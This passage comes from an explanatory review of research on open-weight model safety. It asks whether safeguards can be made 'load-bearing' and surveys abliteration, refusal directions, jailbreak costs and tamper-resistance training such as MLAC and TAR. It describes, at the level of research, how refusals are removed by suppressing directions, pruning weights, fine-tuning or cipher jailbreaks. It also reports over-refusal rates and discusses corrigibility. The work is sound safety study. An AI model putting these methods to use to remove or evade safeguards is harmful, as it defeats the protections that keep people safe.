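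Companies already use a similar comparison to justify releasing models. OpenAI found that its maliciously trained copies of gpt-oss might slightly raise the biological capabilities available from open models but didn't substantially advance them, and this contributed to its decision to publish. Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk, partly because models at least as strong were already downloadable. If that reasoning is right, making these models' safeguards load-bearing would have prevented very little harm. The protection could still be useful in general. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that releases that each add a small and apparently acceptable risk can together create a large one.

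### What honest users lose

Most honest users would never notice that a model's safety was load-bearing, because they run the model as it comes and the damage appears only when somebody modifies it. Wang and colleagues designed their self-destructing models so that people could still fine-tune them for harmless tasks, which would spare many of the honest users who do modify the model.

But being able to alter models is one of the main reasons for having open weights. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) calls them "the lifeblood of open research and innovation". People fine-tune them for languages that large developers neglect, for specialised professional work, and for sensitive data that can't leave a hospital or a company. Some of these people might accidentally trigger damage meant for criminals. The safeguards may also make the model worse before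 anyone changes it. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, methods that withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to reduce a model's general knowledge and fluency considerably. This loss, a form of alignment tax, affects everyone who uses the model.

Load-bearing safety creates a different problem for safety researchers, who sometimes need a model that doesn't refuse. To find out what a misuser could do with Inkling, Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions that complied with harmful requests and tested those. OpenAI did something similar with gpt-oss. An outside researcher who tried this with a load-bearing model would damage it, and the damaged model would do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. The researcher might then report that the model was harmless, even though a misuser with a larger budget could repair it and restore those abilities.

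The developer can avoid this mistake by testing a copy from before the protection was added, but outsiders would have to ask for that copy. Thinking Machines argues that people know how shallow refusal training is only because researchers could study open weights directly, and it compares this work to crash testing cars. A protection that keeps independent researchers from doing such tests also makes it harder to find out whether it works.

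Cybersecurity workers need answers to some of the same requests that criminals make. In AISI's tests, V4-Pro occasionally refused requests, mainly in reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its original code. Malware analysts do this every day. Cybersecurity workers can now remove unhelpful refusals from an open model themselves, but with a load-bearing model they would have to accept the refusals or find another model.

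### When the safeguard itself is wrong

Developers make mistakes about what a model should value or refuse. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. If OpenAI had released the weights, users would have had to fix their own copies, and a load-bearing flaw would have been hard to remove without damaging the model.

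*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) describes a corrigible AI system as one that remains open to correction, shutdown or modification if it goes astray. The correctability objection is that load-bearing safety makes one kind of modification, removing a safeguard, harder for everybody. A gradient step is the same arithmetic whether a criminal or a conscientious engineer runs it, so the damage to the model doesn't depend on the person's reasons. The method also doesn't depend on the safeguard being a good one, so a government could use it to make political censorship load-bearing.

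*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes an extreme version of the problem, in which an agent that modifies itself might change how it learns until it can no longer learn from human feedback. The paper calls this structural incorrigibility, because the agent's structure makes it resist correction even if it has no motive to. A load-bearing model doesn't rewrite itself, and people with a large enough budget could still correct it, but its developer would have deliberately built in a milder form of the same resistance.

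Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, propose three properties that good safety training should have:

- Refusal is distributed, so that it doesn't depend on a few components of the model.
- Safety is separable from capability, so that making the model safer doesn't make it less able.
- Safety is locally correctable, so that people can fix a mistake with a small, targeted edit.

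They trained three base models with 8 or 9 billion parameters to refuse, using three methods on each: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning with added written reasoning that justified each decision, and preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. None of the methods gave any model all three properties.

Preference optimisation produced the strongest refusals. Google's Gemma 2, trained this way, fulfilled none of the harmful requests in one test, but it also refused 31.6% of a set of harmless requests written to look dangerous. Training the models to write out their reasoning before answering made them partly correctable but increased the compute needed to run them.

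To test separability, the researchers gave the models 200 MMLU questions while pushing their activations towards refusal. The score of the Llama model with ordinary fine-tuning dropped from 35.5% to 16.5% under a moderate push, and to zero under a stronger one. Gemma's scores stayed stable. The researchers also tried to adjust refusal through a single attention head, one of the many small components that move information between words, but this didn't work reliably in either of the two models they tested.

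The researchers call the result a trilemma, but a pattern in nine small models doesn't prove that the three properties can't go together. The Llama model's starting score was also not far above the 25% expected from guessing. In one check, 7% of harmless requests switched from refusal to compliance between two runs of the same model.

Their three properties are still useful for seeing what load-bearing safety gives up. It can keep distributed refusal, and if anything needs it, because an attacker can remove a mechanism confined to a few components without changing much else.

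Load-bearing safety gives up separability in at least one direction, since removing safety is supposed to reduce capability. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem tested the opposite direction, by adding safety and looking for lost capability. A load-bearing model could in principle pass their test, if pushing it towards refusal left its capability intact and pushing it away from refusal did a lot of damage. The link found in Llama is the wrong kind for this purpose, because making the model safer reduces its capability.

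The largest sacrifice is local correctability. A small edit that removes an unwanted refusal is very similar to the edit a misuser would make, and load-bearing safety is meant to make the misuser's edit ruin the model. Some corrections could still be possible. When the researchers pushed the preference-trained Gemma model slightly away from refusal, its refusals of harmless requests fell from about 31% to about 20%, while attacks succeeded only marginally more often and its MMLU scores didn't collapse. A load-bearing model could allow this sort of adjustment because its safety score would stay above the developer's threshold s. But if the developer was wrong about what counts as safe, the threshold is in the wrong place, and people can't fix the mistake without pushing the score below it and damaging the model.

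A developer could keep an unprotected copy, correct it, and release a new version. This works for mistakes that the developer recognises and wants to fix, but it doesn't help users who disagree with the developer or whose developer has gone out of business. Özcan and colleagues mention another possibility, an early-stage method that encrypts the weights so that only someone with a key can modify the model. A key can distinguish between people, which gradient steps can't. However, the keyholder then decides which corrections are allowed, and Thinking Machines values open weights precisely because they make a developer's choices "inspectable and revisable" by others.

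### Partial protection and accidental damage

Supporters can reasonably reply to much of this that an imperfect protection can still be worth having. *Investing in Robust Safety Mechanisms is critical for reducing Systemic Risks*, a short position paper, responds to the view that safeguards are futile because anyone can remove them. It argues that research should make removing them harder. *Open Technical Problems* accepts that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and says that practical methods can at best make this "sufficiently onerous".

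A sceptical commenter on the position paper found it hard to imagine open-weight agents that do research online, spend money and create other agents, yet keep following their developers' rules when their owners are free to modify them. This is a good objection to relying on load-bearing safety indefinitely, but it is less persuasive against using it to gain time. AISI describes the months between the release of a closed model and its open equivalent as a chance for defenders to prepare, and a protection that held until the next comparable release would give them a little longer to fix vulnerable systems.

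Making safeguards more expensive to remove will mostly stop people with small budgets. If removing the safeguards and repairing the model cost $20,000, a teenager would give up, but a criminal organisation might not. If the organisation then shared its version online, the teenager could download it, so higher costs work best when such uploads are rare or websites remove them quickly.

Henderson and colleagues add a political reason. If people regularly adapt open models for harm, regulators may restrict open releases altogether, so even an imperfect protection could help keep models open. They also warn that a weak protection could increase the danger if it leads an overconfident developer to release a model that would otherwise have stayed private.

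The objections about narrow aims and switching don't apply when a model loses its safeguards by accident. A company that fine-tunes a model for customer service isn't looking for an unprotected alternative, and it won't spend money to repair a harmful model. Özcan and colleagues point out that standard evaluations often miss accidental losses of safety.

Load-bearing safety could make the accidental loss of safeguards visible. If a company's customer-service model starts to write nonsense, the company will stop and investigate, whereas it might not discover for months that the model has become willing to help with fraud. This only works if the damage is large enough to notice. The company would be better off with plain tamper resistance, which would preserve both the refusals and the abilities, but damaging the model is useful when nobody can make the safeguards survive.

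### What risk frameworks recommend

Current frameworks for managing the risks of open models treat built-in protection as something researchers hope to achieve. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, the company behind the GLM models. It repeats the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s assessment that training models so that their safeguards are hard to remove is promising but so far difficult to achieve robustly. The framework doesn't distinguish methods that make removing the safeguards damage the model from methods that only make removal harder.

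The framework rates data filtering more highly, because nobody can reactivate an ability that a model never learned. It describes filtering as one of the most durable defences available, though not a complete one. Thinking Machines is also interested in filtering, and hopes to separate dangerous capabilities from general intelligence, which is nearly the opposite of load-bearing safety's aim. A developer could try both, but as filtering removes more of the dangerous knowledge, refusals have less left to protect.

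The framework allows full release without extra restrictions only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the original model and the altered versions people might make, including versions without safeguards. When the risk is tolerable only with further precautions, it recommends restricted or gradual release. If removing a load-bearing safeguard reliably ruined the model, a developer could argue that the altered versions were less dangerous and that full release was justified. The developer would need strong evidence. According to the framework, current evaluations can make safeguards look more durable than they are, and developers should test them against the full range of alterations, not just fine-tuning.

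Özcan and colleagues similarly call tamper-resistant methods promising but "early-stage and technically demanding", and want public and private funders to support the research. Companies have had little incentive to adopt the methods. *Open Technical Problems* examined the documentation of ten of the most downloaded open model families released in 2025, including Z.AI's GLM-4.5, and found no mention of tamper-resistance training, though developers may have used it without saying so.

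## Whether safety and capability are already entangled in ordinary models

If safety were already load-bearing in ordinary models, developers wouldn't need special training to make it so. Many researchers describe safety and capability in these models as entangled, and they have experiments to support this. Others have removed the refusals from dozens of ordinary models and found the models almost as capable as before. These results conflict less than they seem to, because removing refusals damages a model's abilities only if the abilities depend on the refusals, and the two can share many parts of the model without that being true.

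### Evidence that safety can be separated

The case that safety can be separated from capability goes back to two papers from 2024. In one of them, *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues scored each of a model's weights by how much it contributed to refusing harmful requests, and again by how much it contributed to answering harmless ones. They used the scores to pick out the weights that mattered for safety but not for general usefulness. Deleting about 3% of the weights this way made the model's safety collapse while its abilities survived, according to *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Deleting a random 3% had almost no effect.

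In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied activations instead of weights. They found one refusal direction per model by taking the difference between its average activations for harmful and harmless requests. They tested 13 chat models, according to Young's *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026). Strengthening the direction made the models refuse, and suppressing it stopped the refusals but left most other behaviour intact. Abliteration grew out of this finding.

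Later researchers have disagreed about whether a single direction controls refusal. Young lists some who found several, and others who found that one direction mostly controlled refusal while smaller ones adjusted it. The number of directions affects how hard refusals are to remove. How much removing them damages the model depends on whether its abilities use the same directions.

### Evidence that safety is mixed with general learning

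*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested an idea for a defence on five Llama and Qwen models with roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters. If safety had its own directions among all the ways the weights can change, a company could fine-tune a model for its own purposes, cancel the part of the change that lay in those directions, and keep both the new skill and the old safety.

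To find candidate directions, they subtracted the weights of a base model from the weights of the same model after safety training. They split the difference into separate directions, ranked these by how much of the change each one accounted for, and took the ones at the top. Together these directions form what researchers call a safety subspace, which contains every change that anyone can make by combining them. The team then fine-tuned the safe model on either maths problems or harmful answers, and calculated how much of the new change fell inside the subspace:

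share inside = ‖PΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖²

Here Δ is the change in the weights and PΔ is the part of that change inside the subspace. If Δ has length 10 and PΔ has length 5, the share is 25%.

If the subspace were specific to safety, harmful training should have put a larger share of its changes there than maths training did, but the researchers found no such difference. However, when they kept only the part of the change inside the subspace, the effects of both kinds of training (higher maths scores and more harmful behaviour) were stronger than when they kept an equally large part in random directions. They conclude that a model's behaviour is more sensitive to changes in these directions, whatever the training is for.

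Next they fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful answers, and cancelled the part of the change inside the subspace. Both harmfulness and maths scores fell. Targeting the subspace reduced maths ability more than cancelling random directions did, and reduced harmfulness at about the same rate.

They also compared the changes from safety, harmful and maths training in pairs. The safety and harmful pair was never the most similar and was sometimes the least, although one might expect these two kinds of training to push in opposite ways along the same directions. The activations for harmful and helpful prompts also occupied overlapping regions.

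This is good evidence against defences that try to protect a fixed set of directions, but much weaker evidence about what an attacker would lose. When Ponkshe and colleagues used separate datasets, they scored the maths-trained models on maths and the harm-trained models on harmfulness, so they didn't measure how much ability a model loses as it becomes harmful.

Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested Wei and colleagues' way of finding safety weights, along with three other methods. Those look for safety in whole neurons, in whole layers, or in the small sets of extra weights that some kinds of fine-tuning add. Li and colleagues argue that a genuine safety region should meet three conditions:

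- Changing the region changes how safely the model behaves.
- Changing it leaves other abilities alone.
- Different sets of harmful requests lead to the same region.

Nobody had properly checked the last condition, so they ran each method with ten datasets and compared the ten regions it found:

overlap = (parts found with all ten datasets) / (parts found with at least one dataset)

A perfectly stable region would score 1. Most scores were between 0.28 and 0.72, and one was 0.01. The researchers couldn't reproduce the layer method at all.

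These scores make the regions look less consistent than they are, because a part counts as shared only if all ten datasets select it. Suppose each region contains 100 weights, of which 80 are common to all ten regions and 20 are unique to that region. Together the regions contain 80 + 10 × 20 = 280 weights, so the overlap is 80/280, or 0.29. With a different pattern of disagreement, the common part could be as small as 31% of each region and still give the same score. A low overlap therefore doesn't show that safety lacks a stable core of weights.

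The researchers then removed from each region the parts that also ranked high for harmless requests. For Llama 2 7B, the overlap across datasets fell from 0.29 to 0.18 with one scoring method and from 0.62 to 0.16 with the neuron method. The model therefore also uses many of the parts identified with all ten datasets for ordinary requests. This makes sense, since a model has to understand a request before it can tell that it should refuse. The remaining parts varied a lot from one dataset to another. But safety collapsed when Wei and colleagues deleted weights of this leftover kind, so an attacker doesn't need to find a region that is stable across datasets.

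### What removing refusals costs

The most direct way to find out whether a model's abilities depend on its refusals is to remove the refusals and test the model. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, did this with six models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. Suppressing the refusal direction changed no model's MMLU score by more than 2.1 points. As a control, they suppressed random directions, and the scores again changed by no more than 2.1 points. The models therefore don't seem to need the refusal direction to answer exam questions.

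After the attack, harmful requests succeeded substantially more often in four of the six models. In Gemma 3 12B they succeeded only slightly more often, and the researchers hadn't found a clean refusal direction, so that model's steady MMLU score is little evidence of whether removing safety harms capability.

One ability did suffer, and it was the one the researchers had set out to study, a model's ability to tell that somebody tricked it into a harmful answer. They asked each model whether it had meant to give the answer it just gave. They then subtracted the share of tricked answers it said it had meant from the share of normal answers it said it had meant. In Gemma 3 27B, this gap stayed near its original level, at about 18 points, when they suppressed random directions, but fell to about 2 points when they suppressed the refusal direction. The model's ability to disown a harmful answer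 therefore seems to depend on its refusal mechanism. The dependence is less clear in some of the smaller models, where suppressing random directions also narrowed the gap. Losing this ability would hardly matter to someone misusing the model.

Young's experiments cover more methods and newer models, including Qwen3.8-27B from August 2026. Young made 42 altered versions of ten models and ran each on five benchmarks of knowledge, maths, instruction-following and coding. The average change ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9. Changes of 1 or 2 points on a single benchmark are within the noise. The alterations also made 41 of the 42 versions more useful in one respect, since they refused significantly fewer harmless requests than the originals did.

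The main weakness of this result is that Young often removed only some of the refusals. The altered models still refused 31.5% of harmful requests, compared with 80.2% for the originals, and removing the rest might have damaged the models more. This is less likely given the altered models that other people had already published. Four of the eight that Young tested refused less than Young's best version of the same model, and their average scores stayed within 1 point of the original's. The published version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of harmful requests.

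Individual skills sometimes declined more. One altered version of OLMo 2 32B, for example, lost 13.2 points on a coding test. Some edits also did much more damage than others. When Young corrected one editing method to suit the design of Gemma 4 31B, the method removed more refusals than before, but the model lost an average of 21.4 points, including 53 on a coding test, and still refused about a fifth of harmful requests. A different method left the same model refusing only 0.6% of them, with an average loss of no more than 4.2 points. Under the formal definition, this one result is enough to show that Gemma 4's safety isn't load-bearing. The TamperBench attacks likewise found a way to remove the safeguards of every model they covered with fairly little loss of ability.

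Larger models don't seem to be any closer to having load-bearing safety. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* estimates how dangerous a model is in practice by multiplying its accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge by the share of dangerous requests it fulfils:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

The safety gap is the difference in this number before and after the safeguards are removed. In the Llama 3 family, accuracy on multiple-choice questions related to biological weapons rose from about 55% in the 1-billion-parameter model to about 85% in the 405-billion-parameter model. Removing the safeguards barely changed these figures. Most of the original models fulfilled fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while some altered ones fulfilled up to 95%. At 95% compliance, the smallest model would score 0.52 and the largest 0.81, so an attacker gains more by removing the safeguards from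 a larger model. The Qwen 2.5 family showed the same trend. Larger models also lost less answer quality from fine-tuning, which is the opposite of what a developer hoping for natural load-bearing safety would want.

None of these studies tested work that takes an agent hours, which might suffer more from the removal of refusals.

### The jailbreak tax

Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards without changing its weights, do reduce performance, sometimes severely. In 2025 Nikolić and colleagues named this loss the "jailbreak tax". To measure it, researchers can train a model to refuse a harmless subject such as maths, so that they can check the answers it gives when jailbroken. Young cites experiments of this kind in which accuracy fell by up to 92%. At first glance, this suggests that a model can't work properly once it has been pushed past its safeguards.

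Stronger models lose much less of their ability when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models, using five benchmarks of biology and other science. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when allowed to think for as long as it could. The researchers work at Anthropic, which would benefit if jailbreaks made its models less capable, so they had no obvious reason to want this result. They advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks weakening a model when arguing that it is safe.

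Jailbreaks lowered scores more on tasks that need more reasoning. Across all the models, they reduced scores by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and by 12.0% on WMDP Bio, which mostly tests recall. Normally, letting a model reason before answering raised its GPQA score by 25 points and its WMDP score by only 1. Zhu and colleagues call the pattern suggestive, because they had just five benchmarks and these differ in other ways too. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, which requires a series of actions, some of the jailbreaks reduced Opus 4.6's performance by an average of 40%.

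The losses are simpler to explain by the extra work of handling a jailbreak than by reasoning depending on safety, though that would also produce roughly this pattern. Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 disguise the request with a cipher, so the model has to decode the question, work out the answer and often encode its reply. Haiku 4.5 couldn't decode some ciphers that Opus 4.5 could. The more text a jailbreak added to the question, the more performance fell. One of the strongest jailbreaks leaves the question in plain language, and it lowered Opus 4.6's performance by only 2%.

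The agentic test supports the same conclusion. Zhu and colleagues ran it on a "helpful-only" version of Opus 4.6, trained to help without the usual refusals. This model had few safeguards left to bypass, yet jailbreaks still reduced its performance by 40%. The loss from jailbreaking therefore comes mainly from disguising the request. Somebody who has removed the refusals from an open-weight model can ask in plain language and avoid that loss.

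### Shared machinery without dependence

Imagine dividing a model's parts into three groups. Only refusal uses group A, both refusal and ability use group B, and only ability uses group C. The sense of harm in the earlier example, which the model uses for both refusals and medical answers, belongs to group B. The overlap between safety and ability is the size of B, but the damage from removing safety depends on A, because an attacker can stop the refusals by disabling A alone. Even if B were a thousand times larger than A, the attacker could remove the refusals without reducing the model's abilities.

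This explains most of the evidence. Ponkshe et al. and Li et al. found that B is large, and Wei et al. and Arditi et al. found something in A. The experiments that measured lost capability confirmed that disabling it lowers benchmark scores only slightly. The model that could no longer disown its harmful answers also fits this explanation, because that unusual ability seems to use A as well.

The same reasoning shows how activations for harmful and helpful prompts can overlap heavily even though a single direction controls refusal. Ponkshe and colleagues measure overlap on a scale from 0, when two sets of directions have nothing in common, to 1, when they cover the same space. If two sets of 100 directions share 99 and the last one in each is at right angles to all the others, the overlap is 0.99. An attacker might need only the direction that the sets don't share, which hardly affects the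 score.

This is consistent with the Llama model's MMLU score falling to zero when researchers pushed it hard towards refusal. A strong push can disturb B or make the model decline everything, including exam questions. Neither effect shows that the model needs its refusals in order to answer.

For safety to be naturally load-bearing, A would at least have to be empty, so that disabling refusal meant disabling something the model's abilities use. Even that might not be enough, because an attacker can adjust a shared part instead of deleting it, and further training might find a setting that still supports those abilities but no longer produces refusals. The abilities would also have to depend on the same feature of the shared parts that makes the model refuse.

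### Why training for ability erodes safety

Safety and ability are strongly linked in ordinary models, but load-bearing safety needs the link to run the other way. Training a model to improve its abilities often destroys its safety, as Qi and colleagues found with harmless instructions, but removing the safeguards can have little effect on what the model is able to do.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured both safety and capability. In one experiment, they trained Llama 3.1 8B further on 256 examples of refusals, after which it refused every harmful request in their test. They then fine-tuned it on harmless instructions from Alpaca, either training all the weights or using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller number of added ones.

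| Harmless examples | Weights trained | Attack success rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0% | 66.5% |
| 100 | All | 85.7% | 52.5% |
| 100 | LoRA | 24.5% | 67.5% |
| 5,000 | All | 74.8% | 30.6% |
| 5,000 | LoRA | 58.8% | 64.5% |

Guo and colleagues describe the loss of ability after 100 examples as mild. The Qwen model they tested lost only 3 to 5 points on MMLU, but this Llama model lost 14, which is substantial. The LoRA results suggest that a model can lose its safety without losing this much ability. After 5,000 examples with LoRA, the model fulfilled most harmful requests but had lost only 2 points on MMLU, whereas training all the weights damaged both safety and ability.

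Springer and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for why harmless training does this. For small changes to the weights, the damage to safety is roughly

damage ≈ ½ (λ₁a₁² + λ₂a₂² + …)

where each a is the distance that the weights move in one direction, and the matching λ is the steepness, or how quickly safety gets worse in that direction. In the small models that they examined, a few directions were very steep and most were nearly flat. Moving 0.1 in a direction with a steepness of 100 does 0.5 units of damage. Moving equally far where the steepness is 0.01 does 0.00005.

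Harmless training can move a model's weights in the steep directions, even though there are so few of them that a random change would miss them almost entirely. In a model with 8 billion weights and 1,000 steep directions, a random change would have only about one eight-millionth of its squared length in those directions. But training doesn't move the weights at random or in a straight line. The gradient changes as the weights change, and this can bend the path towards the steep directions even if training starts out at right angles to them.

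Springer and colleagues prove that, if the path bends strongly enough, the distance moved in the steep directions grows at least as fast as the square of the training time t. Damage grows with the square of that distance, so early in training

distance ∝ t², and damage ∝ t⁴

Doubling the training time then multiplies the damage by 16. This could explain why a model's safety sometimes seems unaffected for a while and then fails suddenly.

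The proof depends on the bending, which the researchers didn't measure because it would take too much computation. Guo and colleagues have some indirect evidence for it. They chose harmless examples whose gradients were least like those of harmful training, so that training would not begin by directly weakening the safety behaviour. Fine-tuning on 100 of these examples still produced attack success rates above 52%. One selection method gave a rate well below that for random examples, so the initial direction does matter, but avoiding a harmful one wasn't enough to protect the model.

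The geometry also suggests why an attacker can destroy safety and keep ability. If safety depends on a few steep directions, a short move in those directions is enough to break it, and ability survives as long as it isn't steep in the same directions. Springer and colleagues take this half of the asymmetry from earlier work, including the finding about 3% of the weights, and don't test it themselves. Measurements by Guo and colleagues fit the explanation. Before the additional safety training, the steepest direction in each part of the model accounted for 49% of the total steepness they measured for refusals, but only 27% for science questions. Ability seems to be spread over more directions, so a small change in a few of them harms it less.

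The two groups disagree about where the steepness comes from. Springer and colleagues assume that safety is already steep in the released model. Guo and colleagues found that safety training had made it about a hundred times flatter through most of the network, and that harmless fine-tuning then made the last layer 11 times steeper. In their account, the fine-tuned model still detects harmful requests, but its last layers no longer turn that detection into a refusal. Copying the final layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one restored 97% of its original preference for refusing.

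A little training also restores refusals. Ten examples of refusals reversed the effect of training on 100 harmless examples and brought the attack success rate back to 0%, and 50 were enough after 5,000 harmless examples. But the Llama model that had lost 36 points on MMLU regained only 2 when its refusals returned. If it had lost those points because it lost its refusals, restoring the refusals should have brought the points back.

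## Training a model to resist harmful fine-tuning

Ordinary safety training leaves refusals easy to remove, so developers who want to tie safety to ability must do so deliberately. The first attempts had the simpler aim of making harmful fine-tuning fail. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model for harm, measures how well this works, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would work less well next time. This is a form of meta-learning, which means training a model to change how it will respond to later training. Developers usually use meta-learning to find starting weights from which a model learns new tasks quickly, but here they want starting weights from which it learns harmful tasks badly.

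### Blocking one task

Henderson and colleagues circulated this idea in 2022 and published it in 2023. They call the goal "task blocking". The released model should do its intended tasks as well as an ordinary model, but training it for a chosen harmful task should be no easier than training a blank model, which has the same design but random weights. Blocking could not achieve more than this, because someone who wants to misuse the model can always start from a blank one.

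They propose two measures of success. One is for a misuser who has only a few examples of the harmful task, say n of them:

advantage with n examples = (best score from the released weights) − (best score from random weights)

"Best" means the highest score the misuser finds after trying as many fine-tuning settings as their budget allows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fine-tuning on 100 examples brings an ordinary model to 80% accuracy and a blank one to 65%, giving the ordinary model a 15-point advantage. A blocked model that reaches only 65% has no advantage. A perfect block keeps the average advantage at zero or below for every amount of data.

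The other measure, the saving in computing described earlier, applies when a misuser has enough data to teach even a blank model the task. Henderson and colleagues left testing it to later work. It is probably the more important measure for chatbots, because anyone can download thousands of harmful examples.

### The inner and outer loops

In each round of their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), an inner training loop simulates the attacker, and an outer loop changes the model that the developer will release.

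In the inner loop, the program copies the current weights θ, adds a small output layer for the harmful task, and fine-tunes the copy on that task for K steps, producing attacked weights θ₁ to θ_K. It then measures the harmful-task loss at each step on examples not used in the attack.

The outer loop updates the original weights:

θ_new = θ − η · ∇[ L_good(θ) − (L_harm(θ₁) + … + L_harm(θ_K)) / K ]

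L_good is the loss on the task that the model should keep, and L_harm is the loss on the harmful task. Because of the minus sign inside the brackets, the update lowers L_good and raises L_harm. The attacked weights all depend on the starting weights θ, so the gradient measures how changing θ would change the attacker's results. The program then discards the copies and begins another round.

The outer loop also improves the attacker by adjusting its learning rate and output layer to minimize the harmful loss. Otherwise the model might learn to resist only weak attacks.

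On tasks with two possible answers, the loss is highest when a model confidently gives the wrong answer every time. But such a model has learned the task perfectly, so an attacker only has to swap the labels. MLAC therefore lets the simulated attacker correct for swapped labels before measuring the loss.

### A test on biographies

The experiment used BERT-tiny, a language model with only about 4 million weights, and a collection of professional biographies. The goal was to keep the model useful for identifying each person's profession while making it hard to fine-tune to identify their gender. Henderson and colleagues had in mind governments that might use similar software to pick out members of a persecuted group. They replaced all the pronouns with "they" and "their" because, with the original pronouns, a model with no pre-training needed only ten examples to exceed 90% accuracy at identifying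 gender, so pre-training gave almost no advantage that could be taken away.

After 50,000 steps of MLAC training, the researchers attacked the trained model. Each attacker had a limited number of biographies and 50 tries to find good settings, such as the learning rate and the number of steps. The researchers repeated this search six times with different random seeds and samples. They also let the attacker choose settings by looking at the full evaluation set, which a real attacker wouldn't have.

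The blocked model identified gender about as well as a blank model, however many biographies the attacker had. This is what "near-random" means here. It isn't the same as guessing, because a blank model can learn something from the examples. An older method, which removes information about gender from the model's activations without rehearsing any fine-tuning, made no apparent difference. Rehearsing 16 steps of fine-tuning was enough for near-random results, even though the real attacks ran for up to 1,000.

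The blocked model could still learn to identify professions, and needed fewer examples than ordinary BERT-tiny. Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours MLAC, because MLAC had already trained the model on professions.

This small test leaves most practical questions unanswered. A typical chatbot has thousands of times as many weights as BERT-tiny, and it writes answers instead of sorting biographies into categories. Gender is also a single label that the developer can specify in advance, whereas a chatbot's refusals cover many kinds of request. The experiment used one pair of tasks and fairly standard fine-tuning, and it didn't test whether the blocked model could still learn other harmless tasks.

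Henderson and colleagues also expect that an attacker could get around the block by resetting parts of the network to random values. They argue that this would throw away some of the benefit of pre-training, which is close to the idea of load-bearing safety. But they didn't measure how much ability the model would lose.

### TAR

Tamirisa and colleagues brought rehearsal to a chatbot, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), begins with a safeguard that needn't be hard to remove, and then trains the model to keep it under attack. The training minimises

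λ_TR · average L_TR(attacked θ) + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

L_TR, the tamper-resistance loss, is low when the safeguard survives a simulated attack. L_retain, the retain loss, is low when the unattacked model still works normally on harmless text. The two λ values set how much each loss counts.

The retain loss combines the ordinary loss for predicting the next token with the squared distance between the model's activations and those it had before the tamper-resistance training. The second term penalises changes in how the model processes harmless text.

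The tamper-resistance loss depends on the kind of safeguard. In the first setting, the model should lack expert knowledge related to biological, chemical or cyber weapons. MLAC's approach of raising the attacker's loss worked badly here. The loss shot up during the first few steps of the simulated attack, but the attacker soon recovered. TAR instead maximises entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

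H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

With four possible tokens, the entropy is 1.39 if the model gives each a probability of 0.25, and 0.17 if it gives one token 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. High entropy on dangerous text means the model predicts the next token poorly. With this loss, the simulated attacker eventually failed at every step of its attack.

In the second setting, the model should refuse harmful requests. The tamper-resistance loss in this setting comes from preference optimisation, and it is low if the attacked model still gives a higher probability to a refusal than to a harmful answer.

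Calculating exactly how a change in the starting weights affects the result of an attack would take a great deal of computation for a model of this size. TAR instead computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones. This assumes that the attack would move the weights by the same amount wherever it started. Each simulated attack lasts 64 steps.

### What TAR withstood and what it cost

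For biological knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues tested 26 fine-tuning attacks with different data, learning rates and other settings. They measured dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions on which random guessing scores 25%. They measured ordinary ability with the MMLU subjects unrelated to the restricted topic.

| Model | MMLU before attack | Dangerous biology before attack | Dangerous biology after attack (average) |
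|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| With the initial safeguard only | 59.7% | 27.3% | 61.6% |
| With TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

TAR kept attackers from recovering most of the dangerous knowledge, but the model lost 12.6 points on MMLU, or about 30% of its margin over random guessing, before anyone attacked it. Reducing the weight on tamper resistance from 4 to 1 raised the MMLU score to 62.5%, but the attackers' average score also rose, to 39.9%.

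The results for refusals were much weaker. Averaged across five attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model. TAR also made the model less safe before any attack, with 31.4% of harmful requests succeeding in the same test, compared with 14.7% for the ordinary model. Its conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. A developer would give up a lot of quality for a small gain in safety that appears only once somebody attacks the model.

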